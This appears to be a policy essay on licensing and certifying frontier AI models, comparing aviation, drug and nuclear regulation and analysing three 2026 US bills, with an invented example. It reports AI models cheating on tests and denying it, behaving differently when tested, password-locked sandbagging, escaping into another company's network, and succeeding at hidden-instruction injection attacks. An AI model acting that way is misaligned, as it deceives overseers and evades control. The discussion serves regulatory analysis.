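| Later updates | Supplement to the application | Supplemental type certificate | License amendment |

Reactor licensing is the best guide to regulating training runs, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether to approve a reactor before the company spends most of the money to build it. But unlike a half-built reactor, which contains no fuel and is harmless, a half-trained model may already be able to write software for cyberattacks, and someone could steal it.

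The comparison with aircraft certification is weakest at the production stage, because every copy of a model is identical and an agency would have no factory defects to look for. The closest equivalent to a factory is the service around the model, including the filters that block dangerous requests, the staff who watch for misuse and the security of the servers. The same model could be fairly safe on one company's service and dangerous on another's.

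A new AI model could be released in stages, much as drug trials expose people to a new drug in stages. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) proposes that organizations defending critical infrastructure get a new model before the public does.

*Certified Safe* turns these comparisons into a full procedure, run by an imaginary Federal AI Administration. A developer would first report how much computation it planned to use. If the total exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the developer would need a training authorization. To apply, it would submit the model's design, a training schedule, its safety and security measures, and a forecast of the model's abilities at several points during training. If the model turned out much more capable than forecast, the agency could demand tighter security or pause training.

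While training continued, the agency would write the certification basis and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met it. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the agency would repeat a sample of them, preferably without telling the developer which ones. A successful developer would receive a "model deployment card" listing the permitted uses, and all other uses would be illegal. The developer would also have to keep testing the model and report incidents.

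Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes phasing in similar approval requirements more gradually. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval both to train and to release. Belfield also proposes that auditors check data centers for secret training by sending coded challenges to random chips, since a chip that answered late might be busy with an unreported run.

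*Certified Safe* describes secret training as a fairly easy problem, because few data centers are large enough for it. It treats secret internal use as a much more serious concern. A developer could copy a model after a supervised training run and put it to work for its own engineers before it was certified. The paper proposes protecting and rewarding whistleblowers, since inspectors would have little to see.

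Both proposals date from 2024, and the pace of development has made some of their assumptions less realistic. *Certified Safe* expected a new generation of models every one or two years. When developers release models every few months, an agency may not have time to write new requirements during each training run. The computation threshold also misses more models over time as smaller ones become more capable. *Certified Safe* notes that a model released in late 2023 outperformed the best model of 2021, which was 40 times its size.

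### The safety case

A safety case is an argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. It is meant to explain why a model is safe enough to release, which a list of test results does not do. The 2026 driverless car bill also relies on safety cases, and operators of nuclear plants already prepare them. Belfield suggests that AI developers submit one before a frontier training run.

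*Certified Safe* recommends laying out the argument as a tree. The top claim might be that offering a model through the company's website will not help amateurs attack hospitals. Below it are smaller claims, for example that the model refuses such requests and that the company quickly bans people who keep trying. The evidence for each claim is at the bottom. A reviewer can then dispute any piece of evidence or any step from the evidence to a claim.

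In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguish four ways a developer could argue that a model is safe: it is unable to cause harm, controls around it prevent harm, it could cause harm but reliably does not, or other AI systems that people have good reason to trust judge it safe. Inability is the easiest to test, but developers lose that argument as their models improve. Anthropic could no longer make it about hacking with Mythos in April 2026.

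An argument from controls depends heavily on whether the controls fail independently. If a filter misses 1 percent of dangerous requests and a separate monitor also misses 1 percent, together they miss 1 in 10,000, as long as their mistakes are unrelated. If one trick, such as writing the request in code, gets past both, they could miss nearly 1 in 100.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Its recent safety case had missed the danger of leaking fuel reaching a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years. An AI agency would need reviewers whose job was to find flaws in safety cases, and who had enough time and access to find them.

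### What a certificate could assert

The weakest certificate would state only that the developer ran certain tests and reported the results honestly. A stronger one would state that the model scored below a set level on those tests. A certificate based on a safety case could go further and state that, with safeguards in place, the risk of a particular harm from the model stays below a set limit when people use it in specified ways.

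No test could support a certificate that said only "this model is safe". Sexton wants reviewers to ask whether a model is safe to release, but concedes that the answer is "an assessment, not a scientific fact", and wants decisions to be temporary and reversible. The memo also wrongly lists cars among the products the United States vets before sale, although carmakers certify their own.

The agency would also have to decide whether to weigh a model's benefits against its risks. The FDA approves cancer drugs that seriously harm some patients, because the disease is worse. Similarly, a model that can break into networks can also find the weaknesses that defenders need to repair. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, blocking a new one prevents less harm. A standard based only on a model's capabilities would ignore both its benefits and the availability of similar models.

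### No agreed limit on risk

The FAA's rules for commercial space launches limit expected public casualties to 0.0001 per launch, or one for every 10,000 launches. Engineers can estimate this from the rocket's failure rate, the path of the debris and the number of people below. Nobody has comparable data for AI catastrophes, and governments have not agreed on a limit. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, they said they hoped to develop proposals for risk thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but the Paris summit did not adopt any.

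*Certified Safe* suggests that an agency might require developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, as British safety law does, instead of setting a numerical limit. This would give the agency a usable rule, but developers and officials would often disagree about what was practicable.

### Too many uses to list

Aviation rules come largely from listing what could go wrong. For example, a flight attendant must have an emergency way into the cockpit because pilots might collapse in flight. *Certified Safe* describes making such a list for AI as one of the hardest parts of its scheme. A general-purpose model has far more uses than an airliner, and regulators may wrongly assume that the worst future accident will resemble the worst past one. An agency could limit the list to a few severe harms, as Romney's bill did, but the certificate would then not cover other harms.

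### Tests can find a danger but cannot rule it out

If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, statisticians can be 95 percent confident only that it affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000 people. (The usual shortcut is to divide three by the number of patients.) If 10 million people then take the drug, up to about 10,000 of them could still have the side effect. The FDA therefore continues to monitor drugs after it approves them.

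The same arithmetic is too optimistic for AI, because attackers look for the requests that work. In January 2025, the institute that later became CAISI published tests of an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers hid malicious instructions in material the agent read. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time, and the testers' strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. When they repeated their attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. A low attack success rate may therefore mean that the testers' attacks were weak rather than that the model is safe.

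Tests are better at comparing models than at showing how safe any one model is. In September 2025 CAISI reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. A gap that large is informative even if neither figure predicts what a determined criminal could achieve.

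CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint study of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026. Their study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), compares Kimi K3 with other models on ExploitBench, which gives a model a known software flaw and measures how often it builds a complete working attack. That is an important skill, but the benchmark does not show whether the model could find the flaw itself or get through a real company's defenses.

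The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that tests before release do not reliably predict how models behave in use. It also noted that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help amateurs make biological weapons. An agency could likewise require caution whenever tests are inconclusive, but models would then fail certification more often simply because the tests were poor.

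### Models that behave differently when tested

Volkswagen fitted 11 million diesel vehicles with software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. An AI developer could cheat in a similar way. *Certified Safe* describes "password-locked" models, which imitate a weaker model until the user enters a password.

A model may also behave differently when tested without its developer intending it. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organization, found that models covertly broke rules less often when their written reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test. The International AI Safety Report found in 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often than before.

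Models also cheat on tests. Britain's AI Security Institute checked five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks, and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Cheating can make a test result wrong in either direction. For example, a model that reaches the answer by a shortcut may score higher than its real skill deserves.

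Testing can be dangerous. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations" during the British institute's tests. The test site would therefore need its own safety rules. Daws (2026) reports in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* that the institute published technical guidance in October 2026 on gaps in how developers train and evaluate frontier models.

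An agency could reduce the problem by making its tests resemble ordinary use, examining the model's internal workings, and comparing test results with what the model does after release. *Certified Safe* would give officials full access to the model for this purpose. None of these methods yet shows that a model is behaving normally.

### Updates and released weights

Developers often adjust a model after release, and new software around it can make it more capable even if the model does not change. *Certified Safe* proposes that developers notify the agency of safety adjustments and repeat a sample of tests while the service continues. The FDA has a related method for medical devices that use AI. Under a 2022 law, a company can get a plan of future changes approved in advance and needs a new review only for changes outside the plan.

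Regulators can underestimate the significance of a change. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX as a new version of an aircraft from the 1960s. During development, Boeing made an automatic control system much more powerful without making sure that the responsible FAA officials understood the change. The system contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

Regulators could ground the 737 MAX, and a developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June 2026. But nobody can recall published weights, and users can often train away a model's refusals at little cost. To certify such a model, testers would have to remove the safeguards themselves and certify what was left. They would also have to allow for tools that people might build later.

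### Would a certificate give false assurance?

The false sense of security that Lyons fears would do harm by leading people to rely more on certified models. If certification halved a model's chance of a serious failure on any given task, but hospitals and power companies then used it for three times as many critical tasks, the expected number of failures would rise by half.

Aviation has an example of a misleading test. Britain certified the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, in 1952. In the company's tests, a section of the fuselage withstood about 18,000 cycles of pressure. In 1954 two Comets broke apart in the air after about 1,300 and 900 flights, killing 56 people. Before the pressure cycles, engineers had put the test section under twice the normal pressure, which made its metal more resistant to cracking than the metal in the planes that carried passengers.

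Supporters of certification reply that drug and aircraft approval began with weak science and improved. The 1938 drug law gave the FDA only 60 days to object to a new drug, and the British streptomycin trial that became the model for modern randomized trials appeared ten years later. According to Biotility, a University of Florida training program, even now nobody has complete information about a drug's safety when it is approved. Aircraft testing improved after the crashes of the Comet airliner. Investigators put a whole fuselage in a water tank and pressurized it until it cracked, and manufacturers learned to test properly for metal fatigue.

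This reply depends on people surviving the early failures and learning from them. Each Comet crash killed dozens of people and left wreckage that investigators could study. An AI failure might leave only computer logs that the developer controls, and the worst failures could kill far more people. Weak certification may also go uncorrected for years, as it did for the 14 years between the two steamboat acts.

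The risk of false assurance is a strong objection to a certificate that claims too much, but a weaker one to certification in general. Customers already rely on assurances that companies publish about their own models. A certificate that listed the harms tested for, expired after a fixed time and required the developer to report incidents would probably mislead people less than those assurances do. An agency should refuse to certify a model when tests for the most catastrophic harms are inconclusive.

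### An example: a model that can hack

Imagine that a company called Larkspur plans a model called Heron. The numbers below are invented, and the procedure mostly follows *Certified Safe*.

Before training Heron, Larkspur reports that it will use 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, five times the threshold. It forecasts from its smaller models that Heron will build working attacks for 30 to 45 percent of the known flaws in a benchmark. It also submits a report from outside security experts who tried to break into its data center and failed. The agency authorizes the training run.

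Halfway through training, an intermediate version of Heron already scores 50 percent. The agency pauses the run until Larkspur has tightened security and produced a new forecast, which is 80 percent. It also adds a special condition requiring Larkspur to test whether Heron can carry out a whole attack on a defended network without human help.

**Before internal use.** Larkspur wants its engineers to use Heron to write code. The company has to show that Heron cannot reach the internet or company passwords, and that staff can see what it does and stop it. Independent testers try to get around the monitoring. The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 gives the agency good reason to insist on these requirements.

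In tests before release, Heron breaks into six of ten simulated company networks with its safeguards off. Larkspur can no longer argue that the model is incapable of serious harm, so its safety case has to rest on the safeguards. To test them, Larkspur recruits 60 people with basic computer skills. Half use the protected version of Heron, and half use only ordinary tools. The Heron group does no better at breaking into test networks.

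Expert testers then make 3,000 attempts to get attack software out of the protected version, and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, an attacker with one account has about a 2 percent chance of succeeding, because Larkspur bans any account after 20 blocked requests. An attacker with 50 accounts can make 1,000 attempts, which raises the chance to 63 percent. The agency therefore requires Larkspur to verify the identity of anyone who asks for advanced security work.

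The agency repeats a secret sample of the experiments and gets similar results. It certifies Heron for one year, only on Larkspur's own servers. For the first three months, only hospitals, utilities and major software companies may use it, so that they can fix the weaknesses Heron finds.

**After release.** Five months later, Larkspur trains a faster version. The repeated tests show that a jailbreak that failed on the original works on the new version, so the agency refuses to extend the certificate to it. The original stays in service. Larkspur then asks to publish the original's weights. Identity checks and bans would not prevent misuse of a downloaded copy, so the agency has to judge Heron by the six networks it broke into with its safeguards off, and the agency refuses the request.

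## The agency designs before Congress in 2026

By early December 2026, members of Congress had written three bills that would let the Commerce Department block a dangerous AI model. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. That week, House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. The third bill is a revised version of the FRONTIER Act, which Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan and California Republican Jay Obernolte first introduced in July. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider SAFE the strongest of the three.

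The numbers for FRONTIER in the table come from the July text, and Trahan may have changed some since. An independent verification organization (IVO) is a government-licensed private auditor that checks a developer's safety practices.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Schiff (D) | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Trahan (D) |
| Who is covered | Developers of advanced models | Developers of frontier models | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with extra duties for large companies |
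| Regulator | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Commerce Department, with powers for CAISI | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests or assesses | IVOs | Government evaluators inside the companies | IVOs |
| Does release need permission? | Yes | No separate license, but models must meet federal safety standards | No |
| Emergency powers and penalties | Government can block dangerous models | Emergency halting orders, power to block a release, civil penalties, liability for a model's unintended actions | Emergency orders lasting 45 or 90 days, fines of up to $10 million a day for defying one |
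| Do stronger state laws survive? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, a month after Schiff introduced MONITOR, so all three are effectively proposals for the next Congress, in which Democrats will control both houses. Their sponsors can still change them before then. When Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released an outline of SAFE on November 19, Beyer was asking experts and committees for suggestions, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs.

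### How FRONTIER changed

FRONTIER began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the draft would have made CAISI permanent and required developers to be audited by CAISI-licensed IVOs, with a fine of $1 million per violation. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the audits could expose companies' trade secrets.

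The draft would also have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance unless Congress narrowed the preemption. Its rules for frontier developers were so close to existing state laws that they would have changed little for the leading companies, while the preemption would have stopped states from passing stronger laws.

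On July 23, seven weeks after publishing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its section on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. It had five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The new text cut the deadline for reporting a safety incident from 15 days to 72 hours and added a public registry of developers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong. It also raised the maximum fine from $1 million per violation to $1 million per violation per day, so a company that skipped an audit for 100 days could owe $100 million instead of $1 million.

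The July bill also defined catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The June draft had no single-incident requirement. Under the July definition, a chatbot that contributed to hundreds of separate deaths would not count. The June draft's list of reportable incidents also left out models that deceive their developers, as the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out. Under the July bill, a developer would have to report a model that deceived it to get around its controls, if this happened outside a designed test and showed that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

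The July bill narrowed the preemption to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. States could still apply their general laws, protect children and regulate how people use AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan describes the clause as a ban on "new substantive obligations", which could be read as sparing existing laws, but also names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the clause's targets. The states would probably have had to go to court to find out which parts of their laws survived.

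Trahan's revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not joined it, though Trahan has said the two are still talking. Preemption probably helped attract Republicans to the July bill, since Obernolte and his cosponsor Scott Franklin both promoted that bill as a national framework. Maloy is an exception, having praised SAFE in the release on the proposal for leaving room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

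### An office with little behind it

The July bill gave most of its powers to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the IVOs. A critic on LessWrong titled a post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, and Trahan's summary supports the complaint. The under secretary appears among the definitions, but none of the summary's nine sections provides for an office, a staff or a budget.

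The under secretary would nevertheless have had 180 days to finish three sets of rules. The first would set the minimum contents of a developer's safety framework, the second would cover the licensing and oversight of IVOs, and the third would define which changes to a model or framework were significant. Major federal rules often take years, and the first car safety agency met a similar deadline mainly by adapting existing standards. The under secretary could have borrowed from state laws for the framework rules, but would have had much less to copy for the licensing of IVOs.

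The thresholds also had a gap. A "large" developer needed more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years. A company that had spent $5 billion on research but not yet sold anything would not qualify. If it trained a frontier model, it would have to publish a report when it released the model, but it would not need a safety framework, an annual audit or an IVO. The under secretary could raise the thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. As developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation, thresholds that can only rise would cover fewer of those developers.

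### Emergency orders

The July bill described its emergency powers in much more detail than its office. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding and expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and expire after 90 days, unless the secretary made a new one. One order of each kind could therefore stop a model for 135 days.

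The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order. Anthropic had none of these protections when the Commerce Department restricted its models in June 2026. These provisions of the July bill address many of the questions legislators asked afterwards.

It would also have made these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would have made the government more predictable but limited its options if the new process failed. An official who used export law again would have had to argue that the restriction was for some other reason.

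An order to suspend a model is of little use if its developer cannot carry it out. On the day Obernolte introduced FRONTIER, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of FRONTIER, wanted to add language on containing models to FRONTIER and get a committee vote in September, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). He was responding to the July escape of OpenAI's models into the network of another company, Hugging Face.

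### Private or government testers

MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on IVOs, while SAFE would have the government do its own testing. Under the July version of FRONTIER, only a "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would have to hire an IVO. The IVO could inspect unredacted records at any time. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

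Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports this design because it keeps technical standards out of the statute. He writes in *The FRONTIER Act is Congress’s best* that assessments by licensed IVOs can change as models and safety methods do. This is an advantage, since Congress would otherwise have to amend the law whenever a test became obsolete.

But under the July bill, the IVO had to judge whether a developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Reasonable people could disagree widely about that for a model that helps both hackers and defenders, and the developer would choose, and presumably pay, the IVO that decides. The bill required the GAO to report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry, apparently to address this conflict of interest.

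Few private testing firms exist yet. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the government should therefore do the testing at first and gradually hand it over to private firms if a healthy market develops. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that government testers could be faster as well as more independent, because there are only about five frontier developers.

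SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. This would need many more people. CAISI has about 30 employees, so assigning all of them to five companies would put six at each and leave nobody to write the standards. The case for government testing therefore depends on Congress paying for it. MONITOR and FRONTIER would move much of the cost to developers, but the government would still need enough experts to notice when an IVO had done a poor job.

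Schiff's view of where testers should sit may have shifted. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called in September for truly independent monitors within the AI companies. These monitors resemble the evaluators in SAFE, although an IVO with continuous access to a company could do a similar job.

### Licensing, standards and the pace of development

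Of the three bills, only MONITOR would require every covered model to be approved before release. Hashim and colleagues describe this as putting the Trump administration's existing practice into law. That would at least settle whether the government has the power to keep a model from being released.

Under SAFE, models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In practice this may differ little from licensing, because a company is unlikely to release a model after evaluators have told it that the model fails the standard. The difference matters more when officials are slow, since a licensing law keeps a model off the market until they approve it, whereas a blocking power usually lets the company release it if they haven't yet objected.

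FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standard for models. The July version would have set minimum requirements for a developer's framework, which describes how the company will manage risks, but two companies could meet them with models that differ greatly in safety.

SAFE is also the first of these bills to deal directly with how fast AI develops. CAISI could require a company to set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" of its models, or on the inputs used to develop them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems would build their successors without human involvement.

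A limit on inputs would be easier to enforce than a limit on capabilities, because inspectors can estimate how much computation a company uses, whereas their tests of capabilities are unreliable. But a limit on computation would miss improvements from better methods, and automated research might produce many of those. In either form, SAFE's limits resemble the adjustable cap that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend.

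SAFE would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. If a model broke into another company's network, the victim could rely on more than ordinary injury law, though the developer still could not pay more than it owned.

### Other plans from the Senate and the companies

Senators were working on other designs before MONITOR. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would have let the government block unsafe models and given AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The bill would still have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws, which is therefore a recent change.

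In October, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks. The same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Cantwell's views may matter more than those of most sponsors because she is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and is likely to lead it when Democrats take control.

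OpenAI published its own blueprint in June. It combined evaluations by CAISI, audits by private assessors, a condition on government purchases and liability for severe harms. The Institute for Security and Technology found two main weaknesses. First, the condition on purchases would be only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with every new frontier model. Second, the liability rule would give the other duties consequences, but OpenAI stated it as a single principle and left legislators to turn it into a workable standard.

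On October 16 Politico published a leaked draft of a proposal that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. The draft would have let the government block a model that posed a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The harm had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. These limits are very close to FRONTIER's.

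Safety advocates attacked the draft anyway. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. A new power with a high threshold can have this effect if it replaces broader powers that officials are already using. The July FRONTIER bill carried some of the same risk because it made its emergency orders the exclusive method. Four days after the leak, Anthropic said it would revise its bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

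In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a stronger plan in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He opposed a general pause, but wanted developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan is closer to SAFE than to FRONTIER, although a fixed wait is simpler than SAFE's power to set limits on growth. Officials would have to decide which models were "much stronger", but would not need to predict how fast capabilities should rise.

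### One model under three bills

The example of Larkspur, the invented company whose Heron model can hack, shows how the bills differ in practice. Suppose all three bills are fully in force. Larkspur earns $8 billion a year and has spent $12 billion on AI over the last three years, so it is a "very large" developer under the July thresholds.

Halfway through training, Heron turns out to be much better at building attacks than Larkspur forecast. Under FRONTIER, Larkspur follows its own framework and keeps training unless its IVO sees an imminent catastrophic risk. MONITOR's approval requirement applies to release, so it does not stop the training run. Under SAFE, CAISI could already have required Larkspur to commit to a limit on how fast Heron's abilities would grow. If Heron exceeds that limit, Larkspur has to stop or slow down training.

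Larkspur then wants its engineers to use Heron to write code. SAFE is the strictest at this stage because government evaluators test the model first. FRONTIER requires Larkspur to cover internal use in its framework and to report any catastrophic risk that arises from that use. Approval required only before public release would come too late to prevent an escape during internal use.

In tests before release, Heron breaks into six of ten simulated networks with its safeguards off, but refuses every request for attack software with them on. Under FRONTIER, the IVO might find that the benefits to defenders outweigh the remaining risk, and Larkspur could publish its report and release Heron the same day. Under MONITOR, an IVO would test Heron, but Larkspur would have to wait for government approval. Under SAFE, Heron would fail if the federal standard counts what it can do without safeguards.

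If criminals found a way past Heron's safeguards three months after its release, all three bills would let the government intervene. Under FRONTIER's July text, the secretary could order Larkspur to suspend Heron for 45 days, which might give the company time to fix the problem. If Larkspur refused, it would owe up to $10 million a day for each violation. Larkspur earns about $22 million a day, so if Heron brought in most of that, paying the fine for a single violation could be cheaper than obeying. But the threat of criminal charges for willful violations would probably persuade its executives to comply.

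If Larkspur published Heron's weights, timing would matter much more. Under MONITOR or SAFE, officials or evaluators would see the model before anyone could download it. Under FRONTIER, the secretary could stop publication only by acting beforehand. A suspension order issued the day after would affect Larkspur's servers but not the copies on other people's computers.

### The eighteen-month wait

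Under SAFE, the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. If the president signed it on July 1, 2027, they would take effect on January 1, 2029. That signing date is optimistic because it is seven months after the discussion draft, while the much simpler Take It Down Act became law eleven months after it was first introduced.

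The number of model generations that would pass in the meantime depends on how often developers release them:

| Time between generations | Generations from July 2027 to January 2029 | Generations from December 2026 to January 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 | 4 |
| 3 months | 6 | 8 |
| 2 months | 9 | 12 |

If the computation used in the largest training runs also quadruples each year, it would be 8 times as great in January 2029 as when the president signed the bill, and about 18 times as great as in December 2026. Evaluators would be testing models very different from the ones legislators had in mind.

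The delay is normal by historical standards. The first standards under the 1966 car safety law took effect almost 16 months after President Johnson signed it. Few car models changed much in that time. An AI agency would need about as long to hire staff and write standards, but AI systems would change several times before the agency finished.

SAFE's emergency orders are meant to cover the wait, but the secretary could use them only after learning of a danger. With no evaluators inside the companies yet, and perhaps no federal incident reporting, the secretary would depend on voluntary testing by CAISI, warnings from employees and whatever companies chose to disclose. The July version of FRONTIER included 180-day deadlines to shorten the wait. If it had become law on the same date, its rules would have been due on December 28, 2027, a year before SAFE's measures began. But agencies often miss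 such deadlines, and an under secretary without an office would be especially likely to miss them.

State laws would fill part of the gap because SAFE leaves them in force. California and New York would already be receiving incident reports, and Illinois's yearly audits would begin in 2028. The gap would be much worse under a bill that overrode state laws at once but delayed its own rules. Combining the June draft's three-year preemption with SAFE's 18-month delay, for example, would have left developers under neither set of rules for half of those three years.

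Congress could also start different duties at different times. Government evaluators need detailed standards before they can fail a model, but companies don't need them to register, report a serious incident or give CAISI access to a new model. Those duties could begin within weeks, and the incident reports would help officials write better standards for 2029.

The date also creates a political problem, because a new president will take office on January 20, 2029, nineteen days after SAFE's main measures would begin in this example. The officials who had spent 18 months writing the standards would leave almost as soon as the standards took effect, and their successors could try to delay or rewrite them, as successive administrations did with the airbag rule.

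## Who would control the agency

Even without a change of president, someone above an agency's officials can usually overrule them on a safety standard. Who that is depends on the agency's design. The table compares four arrangements proposed for AI.

| Arrangement | Who decides whether a model is safe | Who can overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Independent commission | A majority of its members | The courts and, since June 2026, probably the president, who can dismiss the members |
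| Office inside a department | An official such as an under secretary | The department's secretary, the president and the courts |
| Industry-funded body under government supervision | The body's staff and board | The supervising agency, the courts, and the president through the agency's heads |
| Competing private regulators | The private regulator that the developer chooses | Nobody directly, but a government commission can revoke the regulator's license |

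All three December bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, where the secretary could overrule its experts. This has happened at the FDA, which is part of the health department. In December 2011 the FDA was ready to let girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius ordered it to keep the prescription requirement for girls under 17, the first time a secretary had publicly overruled the FDA on such a decision. In April 2013 a federal judge found that her order was politically motivated and reversed it. Courts can correct political decisions, but this correction took sixteen months, which is longer than an AI model usually remains its developer's best.

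### The Supreme Court's ruling on dismissals

For about ninety years, Congress could protect regulators from the president by creating a commission whose members served fixed terms. The president could dismiss them only for cause, which usually meant "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

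The Court overruled that decision 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, without claiming cause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president. The Court counted writing binding rules, judging cases inside the agency and suing in federal court as executive power. An agency that licensed AI models would need at least some of these powers.

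The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but dozens of other commissions have similar protections, which the Congressional Research Service says are on "precarious legal footing". The Federal Reserve is the exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court ruled that the administration had failed to let a Federal Reserve official argue her case before Trump fired her for cause (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The majority based the exception on the Federal Reserve's distinct history, which an AI commission would lack. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule.

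The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a frequent model for AI proposals, has probably lost its protection too. It had already lost some independence in 2025, when Trump issued executive orders that put its rulemaking under White House review and required it to license reactors faster. The orders also required it to consult the Defense and Energy Departments on radiation limits. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* objects that both departments have reasons to hurry because they want electricity for AI.

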